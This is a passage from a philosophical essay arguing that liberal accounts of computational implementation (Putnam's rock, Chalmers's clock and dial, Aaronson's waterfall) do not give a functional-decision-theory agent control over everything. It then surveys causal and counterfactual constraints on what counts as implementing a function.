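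The same answer causes a problem with the rock, because it would count the rock as running the toy agent's algorithm. The mapping f pairs the rock's four regions one to one with the agent's four states and preserves every step she takes. If differences of notation don't matter, r4 is as good a way of writing "one-box" as "une boîte" is. The answer would also count the economy as running the agent's algorithm, since MacAskill supposed that the two are isomorphic.

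The reader offered a way to limit the interpretations. The agent and her simulation differ in weight, power consumption and speed, but these differences are irrelevant to Newcomb's problem, so she can ignore them and use the interpretation that bears on the problem. This helps with a rock that nobody cares about, but not with the economy, which affects how much money she has and therefore her payoffs. To exclude the economy, she needs a reason to think that the simulation's match with her is the right kind and the economy's is not. Isomorphism can't be that reason, because both matches are isomorphisms.

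The foreign calculator still differs in an important way from the rock, whose mapping is a bare list of pairs. The calculator's rule, "reverse the sign", works for every sum, including sums nobody has entered, and one can state it without knowing any of the answers. *Refuting Searle's wall* makes a similar point with whole numbers. If one pairs each step of a computation with its number, a list of consecutive integers "implements" any computer program, but the mapping only lists the steps.

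The isomorphism reply therefore needs a stricter notion of isomorphism, one that requires the pairing to preserve the automaton's whole table and not just a single run. The calculators would still qualify, but Putnam's construction alone would no longer show that the rock does, because, as Chalmers objected, it matches only a single run. This weakens the case for universal dependence, but a part of the economy that matched the agent's whole table would still count as an instance.

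### Which function the agent computes

The argument so far has been about what else implements the agent's decision function, and it has assumed that the agent has one. Liberal implementation makes that assumption doubtful too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when a prisoner who follows FDT considers defecting against her twin, she imagines a world in which "the function she is computing" outputs defect. This presupposes that there is one such function. But Putnam's construction works for her brain as well as for the rock, so her brain also implements the one-boxer, the two-boxer and the ditherer. If every system computes every function, "the function she is computing" does not pick out any one function.

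The formal version of FDT might seem to avoid this, because the agent's model refers by name to the output of her own procedure, so she doesn't have to examine her brain to find her function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this self-reference is harmless. The agent can have a variable for her output without knowing its value, and a theorem the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

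That settles which mathematical function she is thinking about, but it doesn't explain why her hand should follow that function when she reaches for the boxes. Her graph needs an arrow from the variable to her act. Under liberal implementation, she has just as much reason to draw an arrow to her act from the output of the two-boxer's function, or to draw one from her own function to the rock. This result is odder than universal control, because her own body would be no more closely connected to her decision function than the rock is.

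A milder form of the problem remains even if her brain computes only one function. In the formal theory, an agent who observes x sets the variable for her function's output on x, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that if she observes y instead, she sets a different variable. Suppose the twin's cell has a window and the agent's does not. They have the same decision function but different inputs, so strictly they set different variables. To conclude that they will act alike, the agent must either leave the window out of the input or suppose that the function's outputs on the two inputs would change together.

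How she describes the input also affects how many instances she has. She may have none besides herself if she includes every detail of her cell, but a great many if she includes only that she faces a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons as she does. Schwarz raises the same issue when he asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem can hold its output for another problem fixed. If she can't, he warns, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

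Bentham's Bulldog derives a paradox from a case in which somebody is psychologically identical to the agent until the moment of choice and then defects against her. Since the other person defects, it seems she should defect too. But if she defects, they have computed the same function, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have computed different functions, so she should have defected. Her inability to see the other person's choice doesn't resolve the paradox, because the question is what she has most reason to do given all the facts.

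The paradox arises because her act determines, after the event, which function she was computing. This is natural under liberal implementation, where a mapping has to fit only what actually happens. If a person's function instead depended on how she would respond across a range of situations, including ones that never arise, whether the two people shared a function would be settled before either acted. If they shared one, they would choose alike unless one of them malfunctioned. Otherwise, the agent could treat the other's choice as independent of hers.

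FDT thus needs a stricter account of implementation even apart from the case of the rock. Without one, it can't explain why an agent shares her decision function with her twin but not with a causal decision theorist in the next cell. The rock will also have to meet any condition that picks out her function from all the others that liberal implementation assigns to her brain.

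## Whether implementing a function makes a system depend on it

An FDT agent chooses by comparing hypotheticals, so a rock can affect her choice only if it differs between them. The difference must be specific, because she can't put a value on an unspecified change. To supply it, the critic relies on the bridge principle that a system's behaviour subjunctively depends on the output of any function the system implements. Nobody writing about FDT seems to have applied this principle to a rock, so the analysis of the rock that follows is new.

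### Supposing that the function outputs TWO-BOX

The mapping f pairs the rock's four regions, r1 to r4, with the states that the toy agent goes through on her way to taking one box. She now asks what would happen if her function output TWO-BOX. What should she suppose about the rock?

She could keep the rock's history and change the labels, so that the rock still ends in r4 but r4 now counts as TWO-BOX. This is the mapping g, which liberal implementation already accepts, so the rock is still an instance of her. Relabeling changes nothing physical about the rock, and one-boxing is still worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, as if the rock were not there. She can treat the artery in the smoking case the same way. If she only relabels the artery, her chance of cancer is the same in both hypotheticals and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes, as Yudkowsky and Soares intended.

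Alternatively, she could keep the labels. Then r4 still counts as ONE-BOX, and the rock has to end in some other region that counts as TWO-BOX. But f has no such region, because it lists only the four that the rock actually passed through. She has to extend f, and she can do so however she likes. Let r5 contain the states of a rock that lies still and warms by a trillionth of a degree, and let r6 contain the states of a rock that starts to roll and crushes her car. One extension, f5, maps r5 to TWO-BOX, and another, f6, maps r6 to TWO-BOX. Since the rock never enters either region, both extensions fit its history, and liberal implementation has no other standard for judging them.

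| How she supposes TWO-BOX | Region that counts as TWO-BOX | What the rock does | Effect on the value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces f with g | r4 | What it actually did | None |
| Extends f to f5 | r5 | Lies still, slightly warmer | None |
| Extends f to f6 | r6 | Rolls onto her car | She loses the car |

The same gap appears in the formal version of FDT. An arrow in the agent's graph stands for a rule that gives the value of one variable for each value of another. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of Newcomb's problem, the rule for the prediction has four entries, because an accurate predictor predicts whichever choice the agent makes and an inaccurate one predicts the other. A rule for the rock would need an entry for each output of the agent's function. The actual run supplies r4 as the entry for ONE-BOX and leaves the entry for TWO-BOX blank. Until someone fills it in, the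 expected utility of two-boxing has no definite value.

Liberal implementation therefore does not give the agent control over everything. If everything depended on her decision, she would have a definite world to consider for each option, and the objection would be that too much varied between those worlds. Instead, she has a definite list of instances, which includes nearly every object, but no facts about how any of them would have been different. MacAskill's economy example lacks such facts too if the match covers only what actually happened, because a match with a single run does not determine whether her shares would rise or fall.

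An FDT agent might try to fill the gap with her own judgment. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski suggests that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, much as probabilities in a decision problem are for a Bayesian, though he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less. This may help with a predictor whose methods the agent only partly understands, but it helps less with the rock. A Bayesian can revise her probabilities on new evidence, whereas no observation of the rock could favour f5 over f6, because both fit everything it ever does.

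### Why the agent can't relabel her twin

Relabelling looks like the best of these options for a defender of FDT because it makes the rock irrelevant, but if the agent may relabel anything that implements her function, she may also relabel her twin. Suppose that both twins are going to cooperate. The agent asks what would happen if their function output defection, but she holds her twin's behaviour fixed and counts it as the twin's way of defecting. In this hypothetical, she defects while her twin still hands her the money, so she receives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. She therefore defects, as a CDT agent would. For the same reason, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she relabels the predictor's simulation. She could even relabel the movement of her own hand, and then her two hypotheticals would be identical.

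The agent needs a reason to relabel the rock and not the twin. Liberal implementation doesn't give her one, but the twin's dispositions do. Suppose that each twin has two buttons, the left-hand one for cooperating and the right-hand one for defecting. If the experimenters had told both twins that the buttons had been swapped, each would have pressed the right-hand one to cooperate. The twin's brain gives her this disposition before anyone maps her states to anything, and her response shows which arm movement carries out the output "right". So when the agent supposes that their function outputs "right" in the original problem, she knows to imagine her twin in the other room making that movement.

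Calculators are a simpler example. If 6288 and 1048 had added up to 7337, what would the calculator in Paris have displayed? The natural answer is "7337", because that is what it displays for 6288 + 1049. MacAskill's foreign calculator would have displayed −7337. In each case, the machine's responses to other sums determine how it writes each number, so we only need the impossible supposition to specify which number. Putnam's rock has no inputs, so it has no other responses that could determine how it would "write" TWO-BOX.

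This also separates the problem of the rock from the problem of counterlogicals. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that an FDT agent won't need a general theory of impossible suppositions, since she only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output. With a complete theory of counterlogicals, she might be able to answer that question, but she still wouldn't know where the rock would have gone. She would know what follows logically if the function had a different output, but not which region of the rock's phase space stands for that output.

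*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point against Putnam while proposing a measure of intelligence. Every system would be infinitely intelligent on this measure if Putnam's construction counted, so the paper counts only outputs that are independent of one another. It argues that relabelling a wall's states after the fact does not create such outputs, because the wall's earlier states determine its later ones and because its molecules give no independent outputs in response to distinct inputs. The first reason can't separate the wall from a twin, since a deterministic twin's earlier states determine her later ones too. To separate them, the argument has to rely on the second reason, about responses to distinct inputs.

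### Two readings of the bridge principle

The critic can reply that she is only applying FDT's own definition. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their definition of subjunctive dependence with the words "we will say", so it stipulates how to use a phrase. It does not require that a system would have behaved differently if the function's output had been different. Given liberal implementation, the rock's behaviour therefore depends on the agent's function by definition, and FDT requires the agent to change everything that depends on that function. If there is no fact about how to change the rock, the critic will say, then FDT requires something the agent cannot do.

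She is right about the wording, but when Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the scribe and the pink calculators, they use a different test, which is whether one thing would vary with another. Soares and Levinstein infer this covariation from the definition. Because functions can have many instantiations, they write, all instantiations "will counterfactually co-vary" in the scenarios that an FDT agent imagines. They treat covariation as a consequence of sharing a function, not as a further condition that a system has to meet. The inference is safe for twins and calculators, but if any mapping counts as implementation, the rock is a counterexample.

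The bridge principle can therefore mean two things. If "depends on the function" just means "computes the function", the principle is true by definition, but the agent cannot use it to work out how the rock would have been different. If it means "would vary with the function's output", she can use it to construct a hypothetical, but the principle is then a substantive claim, and it is false of the rock. The argument for universal control switches between these meanings. The rock counts as depending on her only in the first sense, but the conclusion that she controls it requires the second.

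That refutes the claim that an agent controls everything, but a defender who accepts liberal implementation still has to amend Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. As stated, it leaves FDT without definite advice when combined with liberal implementation.

The obvious amendment is that a system's behaviour subjunctively depends on a function's output if and only if the behaviour would vary with that output. This excludes the rock, keeps the twin, and adds the scribe's note and the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which the original definition left out. *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes a similar but narrower amendment, on which a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that choosing the agent's source code can't confound. A reader summarized this as "correlations that aren't destroyed by changing the source code",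 while conceding that the criterion isn't perfect. It works well for a predictor who inspects the code, because she would inspect the new code as well, but less well for the alien calculator. If someone rewired only the calculator in Paris, the alien one would go on adding as before, and the two displays would no longer match. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the aliens as a case of dependence without an obvious causal link.

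The simpler amendment inherits FDT's lack of a theory of counterlogical suppositions, because "would vary with the output" is a counterlogical. It also needs a way of matching physical behaviours to outputs that is fixed before the actual run, since otherwise one could choose f6 and declare that the rock would have varied. And the agent needs another way to find out what covaries with her, because she can no longer infer it from the fact that something computes the same function. Even then, covariation may not stop triviality arguments, although philosophers have presumed that causal or counterfactual requirements on implementation would. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a result by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. If one allows a sufficiently free translation between a physical system and an abstract model, the system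 can give the right answer to every question the model raises about what would have happened under other conditions. Covariation therefore excludes the rock only if something also limits the translation.

### Aaronson's waterfall

One way to limit liberal implementation is to ask how much of the computation happens in translating physical states into computational ones. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, does this in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), where he tries to refute what he calls the waterfall argument. He attributes versions of it to Putnam and Searle.

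The argument starts with a waterfall, such as Niagara Falls. Choose n of its initial states, s1 to sn. Under the laws of physics, each si leads to a final state ti, and if the laws are reversible, no two of these final states are the same. Now take any permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to n, meaning any rearrangement of them. Label each si with the number i and each ti with the number σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall takes every number i to σ(i), so one can say that it computes σ, and σ could encode anything, such as good play in chess.

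This version is harder to dismiss than Putnam's because it covers many inputs. For example, an FDT agent takes one box if the predictor is right 99% of the time and both boxes if it is right half the time. We can label two initial states of the waterfall with these situations and label the final states that follow them ONE-BOX and TWO-BOX. Under these labels, the waterfall would have given the agent's answer in either situation, and there is even a final state for the output she does not choose. Checking responses to other inputs therefore distinguishes the twin from the rock, but not from this waterfall.

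Aaronson points out that anyone using the waterfall to play chess would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another for reading a good move off the final state. Complexity theorists call this a reduction, because it reduces playing chess to simulating a waterfall. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself and make no essential use of the water. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good algorithm that needs about as much time and memory and never consults it. If he is right, there is an observer-independent sense in which the waterfall has nothing to do with chess.

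He anticipates the objection that he presupposes this conclusion by assuming "reasonable" encodings of the waterfall's states. He answers that people commit to an encoding whenever they state a computational problem. Factoring is trivial if the numbers are given as products of primes, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy. The example shows that the assumption is ordinary, but it does not define what makes an encoding reasonable.

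Aaronson gets closer to a definition by comparing the waterfall with a problem in complexity theory. Theorists wanted to identify the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast). They define these as the problems that all the others reduce to, but they allow only weak reductions, such as ones with very little working memory. A reduction allowed polynomial time could ignore the problem it is supposed to use and solve the original one directly, so every problem would count as one of the hardest. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is empty unless the equivalence can be shown with means too weak to solve either problem.

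Aaronson does not discuss decision theory, but his lesson explains why MacAskill's calculators differ from the rock. Nobody can add 6288 and 1048 just by changing a sign, so the calculators must be doing the adding. With the rock, whoever picks f over g has already solved the agent's problem, and the rock has contributed nothing. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that someone who knew the right mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the correct output. That output would be correct because of the work that went into the mapping.

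For a single object, the agent can ask whether anyone could find the mapping without first working out what she will choose. Such a mapping may still be hard to find. If a predictor encrypts a simulation of the agent, an outsider might need longer to break the code than to think through Newcomb's problem. But the predictor chose the key without knowing what the agent would choose, and anyone who has the key can learn something from the simulation. Whoever writes the labels for the rock has to work out the agent's choice first, so she learns nothing new by using them.

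This test is less rigorous than it may sound when applied to a single decision. Aaronson's conjecture is unproved, and complexity theory deals with how the work grows as problems get larger, whereas the toy agent has one small problem. Aaronson notes a similar difficulty with ordinary chess, where perfect play on an 8-by-8 board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so strictly speaking it is no obstacle in the theory. But with the toy agent, one can see directly that f and g differ only in the answer.

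A believer in liberal implementation can object that the test concerns what people can find out, not what the rock does. Several readers of *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* raise this objection in the comments, and one points out that a mapping is inert and doesn't push the popcorn around. This is a fair defence of liberal implementation, which requires only that a mapping exist. But it does not restore the rock's influence on the agent's choice, because she constructs hypotheticals in order to choose, and she can put into them only what she can work out from supposing a certain output. She can work out what a calculator's twin displays from the calculator's output, but she can work out nothing about the rock from her own output unless she first makes up labels that contain the result.

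A recording of the agent's run would pass the test, since a viewer can see her take one box without having to solve the problem. The film also depends on her output, as the scribe's note depends on the calculator, because a different choice would have produced a different film. But the film need not implement her function. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which is about minds rather than choices, criticizes the mere replay of a trace for having too few counterfactuals.

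## Causal and counterfactual constraints on implementation

Most philosophers would dismiss the rock more directly, by saying that it doesn't implement the toy agent at all, because implementing a computation requires more than a mapping that fits a single run. They disagree about what else it requires. An account that excludes the rock is of little use to an FDT agent if it also excludes her twin or the predictor's simulation.

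### Inputs and outputs

Putnam himself sets the weakest requirement, since he did not think that inputs and outputs can be mapped as freely as internal states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Chalmers shows how permissive this still is with an example of two machines that output zero for every number they receive. One does nothing else. The other first does a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime, then outputs zero regardless of the result. The machines have the same input-output behaviour, so if Putnam is right, the simple one also tests for primes.

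Functionalists had reason to worry about treating these two machines as equivalent, since that would make having a mind a matter of behaviour alone. Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to worry, because they require only that the machines compute the same function, and these two do.

FDT has more trouble with what counts as the same output. The toy agent outputs ONE-BOX by reaching for a box. Requiring every instance of that output to be a hand reaching for a box would exclude the rock, but it would also exclude the predictor's simulation, which ends with a pattern of charge in a memory chip. FDT recommends one-boxing partly because that pattern can be the same output as the agent's reach. The aliens' calculator raises the same difficulty, since it presumably doesn't write its answers in our numerals.

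A functionalist can sometimes avoid this problem by moving the boundary of the system inward. Chalmers considers a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and who therefore seems to have no inputs or outputs. He replies that the person's inputs are stimulations of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, and that her state would still change if she received them. This works for comparing one brain with another but doesn't help with a simulation, which has no optic nerve.

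The FDT agent therefore has to allow coded inputs and outputs, which the rock can also have. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a rock with some marks that encode an automaton's inputs and others that encode its outputs. If one mark on the rock outside the agent's window stands for "the predictor is right 99% of the time" and another stands for ONE-BOX, the rock has the same input and output as she does. So the rock is still an instance of her algorithm unless she restricts which codes are allowed.

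### A clock and a dial

Many philosophers would also require an implementation to support counterfactuals. Chrisley (1995) points out that even Searle accepted this requirement as part of a definition that would exclude his wall. In Chalmers's version, if a system were in a physical state that maps to A, it would go into one that maps to B, however it had reached the first state. He calls this a strong conditional and allows that it might make an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

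In reply to a related demand, Putnam complained that counterfactuals rest on similarity between possible worlds, a notion even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers answers that strong conditionals must hold in all or most situations in which the system is in the relevant state, as a law of nature does, and that they don't compare worlds. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual condition around them, that would not be a law of gravity.

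Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy the strong conditionals, since a stray photon could have put it in a different state and its mapping doesn't cover the states that the agent never enters. But Chalmers proves that every system with a clock and a dial satisfies them all for every automaton without inputs, and so implements every such automaton. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. He thinks that most physical systems probably contain one, perhaps in their patterns of radioactive decay. A dial is a part with many possible positions that stays in whichever one it is put in, and a mark on the rock can serve as one.

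The toy agent shows how the proof works. Give her table two states that she never enters: D, which leads to B, and TWO-BOX, which leads to itself. The rock's mark is actually in position 1. The mapping gives a label to every combination of clock state and mark position:

| Position of the mark | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | A | B | C | ONE-BOX |
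| 2 | D | B | C | ONE-BOX |
| 3 | TWO-BOX | TWO-BOX | TWO-BOX | TWO-BOX |

The mark stays where it is and the clock moves one column to the right at each step. If the rock were in the state labelled D, it would go into one labelled B, as the agent's table requires, and the same holds for every other entry, so the rock is an instance again. This requires that the clock never run out of states, which Chalmers considers realistic enough because physical quantities vary continuously.

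The rock now has states that count as TWO-BOX, which Putnam's construction didn't supply. But the agent still can't infer from them how the rock would differ if she took both boxes. She would have to imagine the mark jumping from position 1 to position 3, which no rule for the clock and the dial allows. She could also just as well have labelled position 7 TWO-BOX.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Their tables are unbranching sequences that end in cycles, whereas an automaton with inputs can branch. Suppose that in state A the agent hears how accurate the predictor is. She goes to ONE-BOX if she hears "99%" and to TWO-BOX if she hears "50%". The clock in the rock advances in the same way whatever anyone says in the room, so the rock can't follow both branches and is no longer an instance of the automaton.

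Some objects still implement many automata. Chalmers defines an input memory as a part of a system that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. He proves that every system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output dependencies as the system. The proof works because different input sequences never lead to the same physical state, so one can label each resulting state with whatever state the automaton would be in. An awkward consequence, which Chalmers draws, is that a machine that only outputs zero would also be testing for primes if someone gave it a dial and a memory. People who behaved alike would implement the same automaton as long as each carried a dial and a video camera.

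The more worrying case for decision theory is a security camera that records the predictor's announcement. If we label a recording of "99%" as ONE-BOX and a recording of "50%" as TWO-BOX, the camera would have matched the agent's output in either case, and its transitions are lawful. To deny that the recording is an output, the agent needs a reason to treat the pattern of charge in the camera differently from the one in the predictor's computer, which she has already accepted as an output. If she accepts both, when she supposes that her function outputs TWO-BOX, she has to imagine that the camera recorded "50%", even though she has just heard the predictor say "99%".

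### States with separate parts

Chalmers attributes these results to the use of automata whose states have no internal structure. He proposes instead combinatorial-state automata, whose states are vectors [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] with a value for each of n components. A rule for each component determines its next value from the input and the current values of all the components. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and the regions must affect one another according to these rules.

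The number of requirements grows exponentially with the number of components. If each of n components has k possible values, there are kⁿ joint states, and the system must have a lawful transition from each. An agent with ten two-valued components has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, so the system must satisfy 1,024 strong conditionals, each of which fixes the next value of all ten components. If the agent can also receive either of two inputs, the number of conditionals doubles to 2,048. A run of fifty steps would test at most fifty of them.

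An ordinary automaton can also have 1,024 states, but it is much easier to find in a rock because whoever makes the mapping can choose a region of the rock's phase space for each state separately. For the combinatorial automaton, they must first divide the rock into ten parts and sort each part's possible conditions into two groups, without regard to the other nine. All 1,024 combinations of one group from each part must then lead to the right successors, and nothing about an ordinary rock makes that likely.

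An input memory no longer helps, either. Suppose an automaton has three components and each part of a physical system keeps its own record of the inputs. The state [a, b, c] with input I then becomes [aI, bI, cI]. But the automaton's rule for the first component almost certainly depends on the other two, and aI contains nothing about b or c, so no single label for aI could be right for every combination of b and c.

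Chalmers finds a way around this, in which each part records the states of all the parts, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. One can then label the parts so that every conditional is true. But the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. With ten components, they would be 10¹⁰⁰ times as long. No realistic system could keep such records, so the rock is not an instance, and neither is any similar object that an agent could meet.

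Chalmers is still troubled that such a system is logically possible, since it doesn't seem to carry out the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition in the table, or requiring that the recorded information be causally relevant, but he doesn't spell out either idea. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises the question of whether a stronger triviality argument could succeed even against this kind of automaton.

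The requirement that components occupy distinct regions is the main reason a combinatorial automaton is harder to implement than an ordinary one. Without it, any system that implements the ordinary automaton with 1,024 states would also implement the combinatorial one. We could define "component 1 has value 0" as the disjunction of all the physical states that map to vectors beginning with 0, and define the other components in the same way. The system would then count as having ten components even though it isn't physically divided into ten parts.

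Chalmers concedes that the requirement may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever it has free space, so a component of the automaton has no fixed region. A predictor might well run her simulation of the agent on such a computer, and FDT needs to count that simulation as an implementation. He suggests a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a more complex automaton under the strict rules, and a purely mathematical relation that tracks where each value is stored connects that automaton to the original one.

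Combinatorial automata pose another problem for FDT, because which ones a system implements depends on its design. Two calculators with different circuits have different components, so they can implement different combinatorial automata while giving the same answers. If every instance has to implement the agent's own combinatorial automaton, then an alien who computes the same decision function by other means is not an instance. Yudkowsky and Soares want to include such cases. They could require only that an instance implement some combinatorial automaton that computes the function. The rock would still not count, because it doesn't respond to the predictor's announcement as the function requires. But the camera would count again, because it implements a very simple automaton that copies what it hears, and we have agreed to call one copy ONE-BOX and the other TWO-BOX.

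### Contrived labels

The camera's transitions are real, so the problem must be its labels. In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) tried to exclude contrived labels directly. He held that a thing computes if it is the right kind of model of a formal description of an algorithm and of a machine that can run it, and that the difficulty is saying which kind is right.

Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* describes how one would prove that a wall runs WordStar. One runs WordStar on an actual computer, records the contents of all its registers at every step, and then pairs those contents with successive states of the wall. Copeland objects that all the computing took place outside the wall, that the labels cover only the period of the recording, and that the wall doesn't support the right counterfactuals. He therefore requires that nobody make up the labels in an "honest" model after the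 fact, and that the appropriate counterfactuals about the machine's behaviour be true. He considers either condition enough to exclude the wall, and each also excludes the rock under Putnam's mapping.

In 1998 Scheutz described a wall that he thought met both conditions. He treats the wall as receiving inputs at its outer surface and having its internal states in its interior. He divides a period of time into consecutive intervals and labels the condition of the surface during each interval with the next character of the automaton's input. He then labels the condition of the interior during the following interval with the state that the automaton's table prescribes. Scheutz says that the rule for assigning these labels is fixed in advance for every possible input, so he doesn't make them up after the fact. He also regards the demand for counterfactuals as "vacuously satisfied", because each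 set of labels covers only one sequence of inputs.

I don't think this meets either condition. Suppose we apply Scheutz's method to the agent's problem and a rock. If the input is "99%", we label the state of the rock's surface "99%" and the interior state that follows ONE-BOX. If the input is "50%", we label the same surface state "50%" and the same interior state TWO-BOX. Only the rule for making labels existed beforehand, and someone has to look up the agent's answer to write the labels themselves. The counterfactuals were required to establish what the same object would do with a different input under the same labels, which Scheutz's labels don't determine.

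He also argues that the requirement is unreasonable, because a personal computer would stop following its program in a strong magnetic field. But Chalmers's strong conditionals can make an exception for extraordinary surroundings, and hearing "50%" instead of "99%" is not extraordinary. Scheutz took his construction to show that philosophers need a better theory of implementation, and did not conclude that walls really compute. He later argued in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999) that matching physical states with the states of standard abstract machines can't overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposed replacing implementation with a notion of realizing a function, which he developed from physical theories.

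The camera is a better counterexample to Copeland's conditions than the wall. We can label its recordings before the predictor speaks, so the labels aren't made up after the fact, and the counterfactuals are true. Yet the camera does nothing to solve Newcomb's problem. *What does it mean for a system to compute? (2025)* describes a constraint like Aaronson's, which people often impose without stating it. The map itself may not contain a hidden non-trivial computation. One can enforce this by requiring that the map be computable in polynomial time in both directions.

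Like Aaronson's test, this helps more with a realistic agent than with the toy agent's one small problem. To label every possible recording with a person's choice, someone would have to work out each of those choices for her.

### Whether unused branches can matter

All of these constraints except the one on inputs and outputs assume that a system's computation depends partly on what the system would have done. Bishop rejects this assumption for consciousness. He imagines a robot, R1, with the kind of program that would give it experiences if any program could. The robot looks at a red square the whole time and keeps reporting its colour. Bishop deletes the branches of the program that the robot does not enter, one by one, until only a single sequence of states remains. He calls the result R2. Putnam's mapping could match R2's states to those of a rock.

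If R1 sees red and R2 experiences nothing, the experience must change somewhere between them. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a sequence of states that neither of them enters. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting unused code could change what a robot feels. He also answers the objection that R2 is no better than a clockwork toy because it doesn't respond to its surroundings. If a fault left a picture of a red square permanently in R1's image store, R1 would no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program would receive the same data and run as before, so its experience should be the same.

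*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes the underlying tension between computation, which essentially involves counterfactuals, and consciousness, which seems not to. Counterfactual reliability also makes computers useful as tools. Counterfactuals seem to matter for decision theory as they do for tools. It seems odd for unused code to affect the robot's experience, because an experience goes on in the robot during the run. But whether a twin's act depends on a function is not an event during the run, and it isn't odd if what the twin would have done partly settles it.

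Unused branches of a program can affect what an agent should do. Suppose that a program in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with players who reason as it does and defects against everyone else. An FDT agent who reasons in the same way should cooperate with it, and each of them receives $1,000,000. Now suppose that the program never had the branch for other players and cooperates with everyone. It does exactly the same thing on this run, but its cooperation doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, so she should defect and take $1,001,000.

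Bishop's procedure complicates the example, because an engineer must know which path the program will take before she can delete only the branches it won't enter. She has to watch it run or work out its output herself. If she would have kept the defecting branch if the program had been going to defect, the remaining code depends on the decision function, much as a film of the agent does, and the FDT agent should cooperate with it. The agent should still defect against an identical program that somebody wrote without considering how anyone reasons, because the two programs came about differently, even though they implement the same thing.

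Bishop deletes only a program's responses to other inputs, but an FDT agent needs those responses to identify the function the program computes. They might seem irrelevant because she keeps her input fixed and supposes a different output, for which a deterministic program has no branch anyway. But a program that can only cooperate fits "cooperate with those who reason alike" and "cooperate with everyone" equally well, and the two functions would lead her to opposite decisions. Bishop's argument may therefore succeed against functionalist theories of experience without giving her a reason to include the rock in her hypotheticals.

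### States that belong to the system

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), which is again about consciousness, proposes conditions meant to exclude every computation that exists only because an observer has imposed a map. First, a computational property must remain the same when we rename the system's variables. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone calls it, whereas one side of a coin is "heads" only by convention. The system's variables must also constrain one another, and this organization must show up in how the system responds to interventions. A strip made of two metals that bends as it warms responds reliably to interventions, but it fails because, described simply, it has only one variable.

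A rock with a clock and a dial fails for a similar reason, since neither of its two variables affects the other. Putnam's original rock fails even earlier. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, also by Kanai and Ma, adds the condition that a system's current group of states, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next group. A stray photon is enough to break this condition.

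Ma and Kanai admit that scientists still have to decide where a system's boundary lies, how to divide up its states and which interventions to consider, but they deny that this makes computation a matter of interpretation. Someone who calls a voltage "1" instead of "0" can't be wrong about the circuit, because both names lead to the same predictions, but will predict effects that don't occur if they divide the circuit into the wrong parts. An FDT agent could test a supposed twin in the same way by finding out how it responds to other problems, and the rock would fail this test.

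These conditions, however, demand more than FDT needs in two respects. First, they exclude lookup tables, which list an answer for every possible input and lack the internal organization that might matter for experience. But a complete table of the agent's choices would still compute her decision function. Second, Kanai and Ma count a counterfactual branch only if the component responsible for it is active on the actual run, partly because they share Bishop's doubts about idle machinery. Suppose the predictor's simulation has a separate subroutine for coin-flipping predictors. That subroutine is idle in the agent's actual problem, but it is part of what makes the simulation compute her function rather than the function that always takes one box.

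A simpler construction suits FDT better. It counts two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour therefore have the same structure, even if one is a lookup table and the other a brain. In the same paper, Kanai and Ma describe this construction as their earlier attempt and reject it as insufficient for consciousness. But it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by computing the same function, and it doesn't require anyone to label the internal states. It applies only after someone has fixed the inputs and outputs, so an agent who wants to use it on the predictor's computer still has to say which pattern of charge is the simulation's choice.

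## What causal constraints leave undecided

Causal and counterfactual constraints exclude the rock, but a system that satisfies them can still compute more than one thing. An electronic component can compute two functions at once, depending on which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Even if everyone agrees on which function a system computes, they may be unable to say which algorithm it uses.

### One component, two functions

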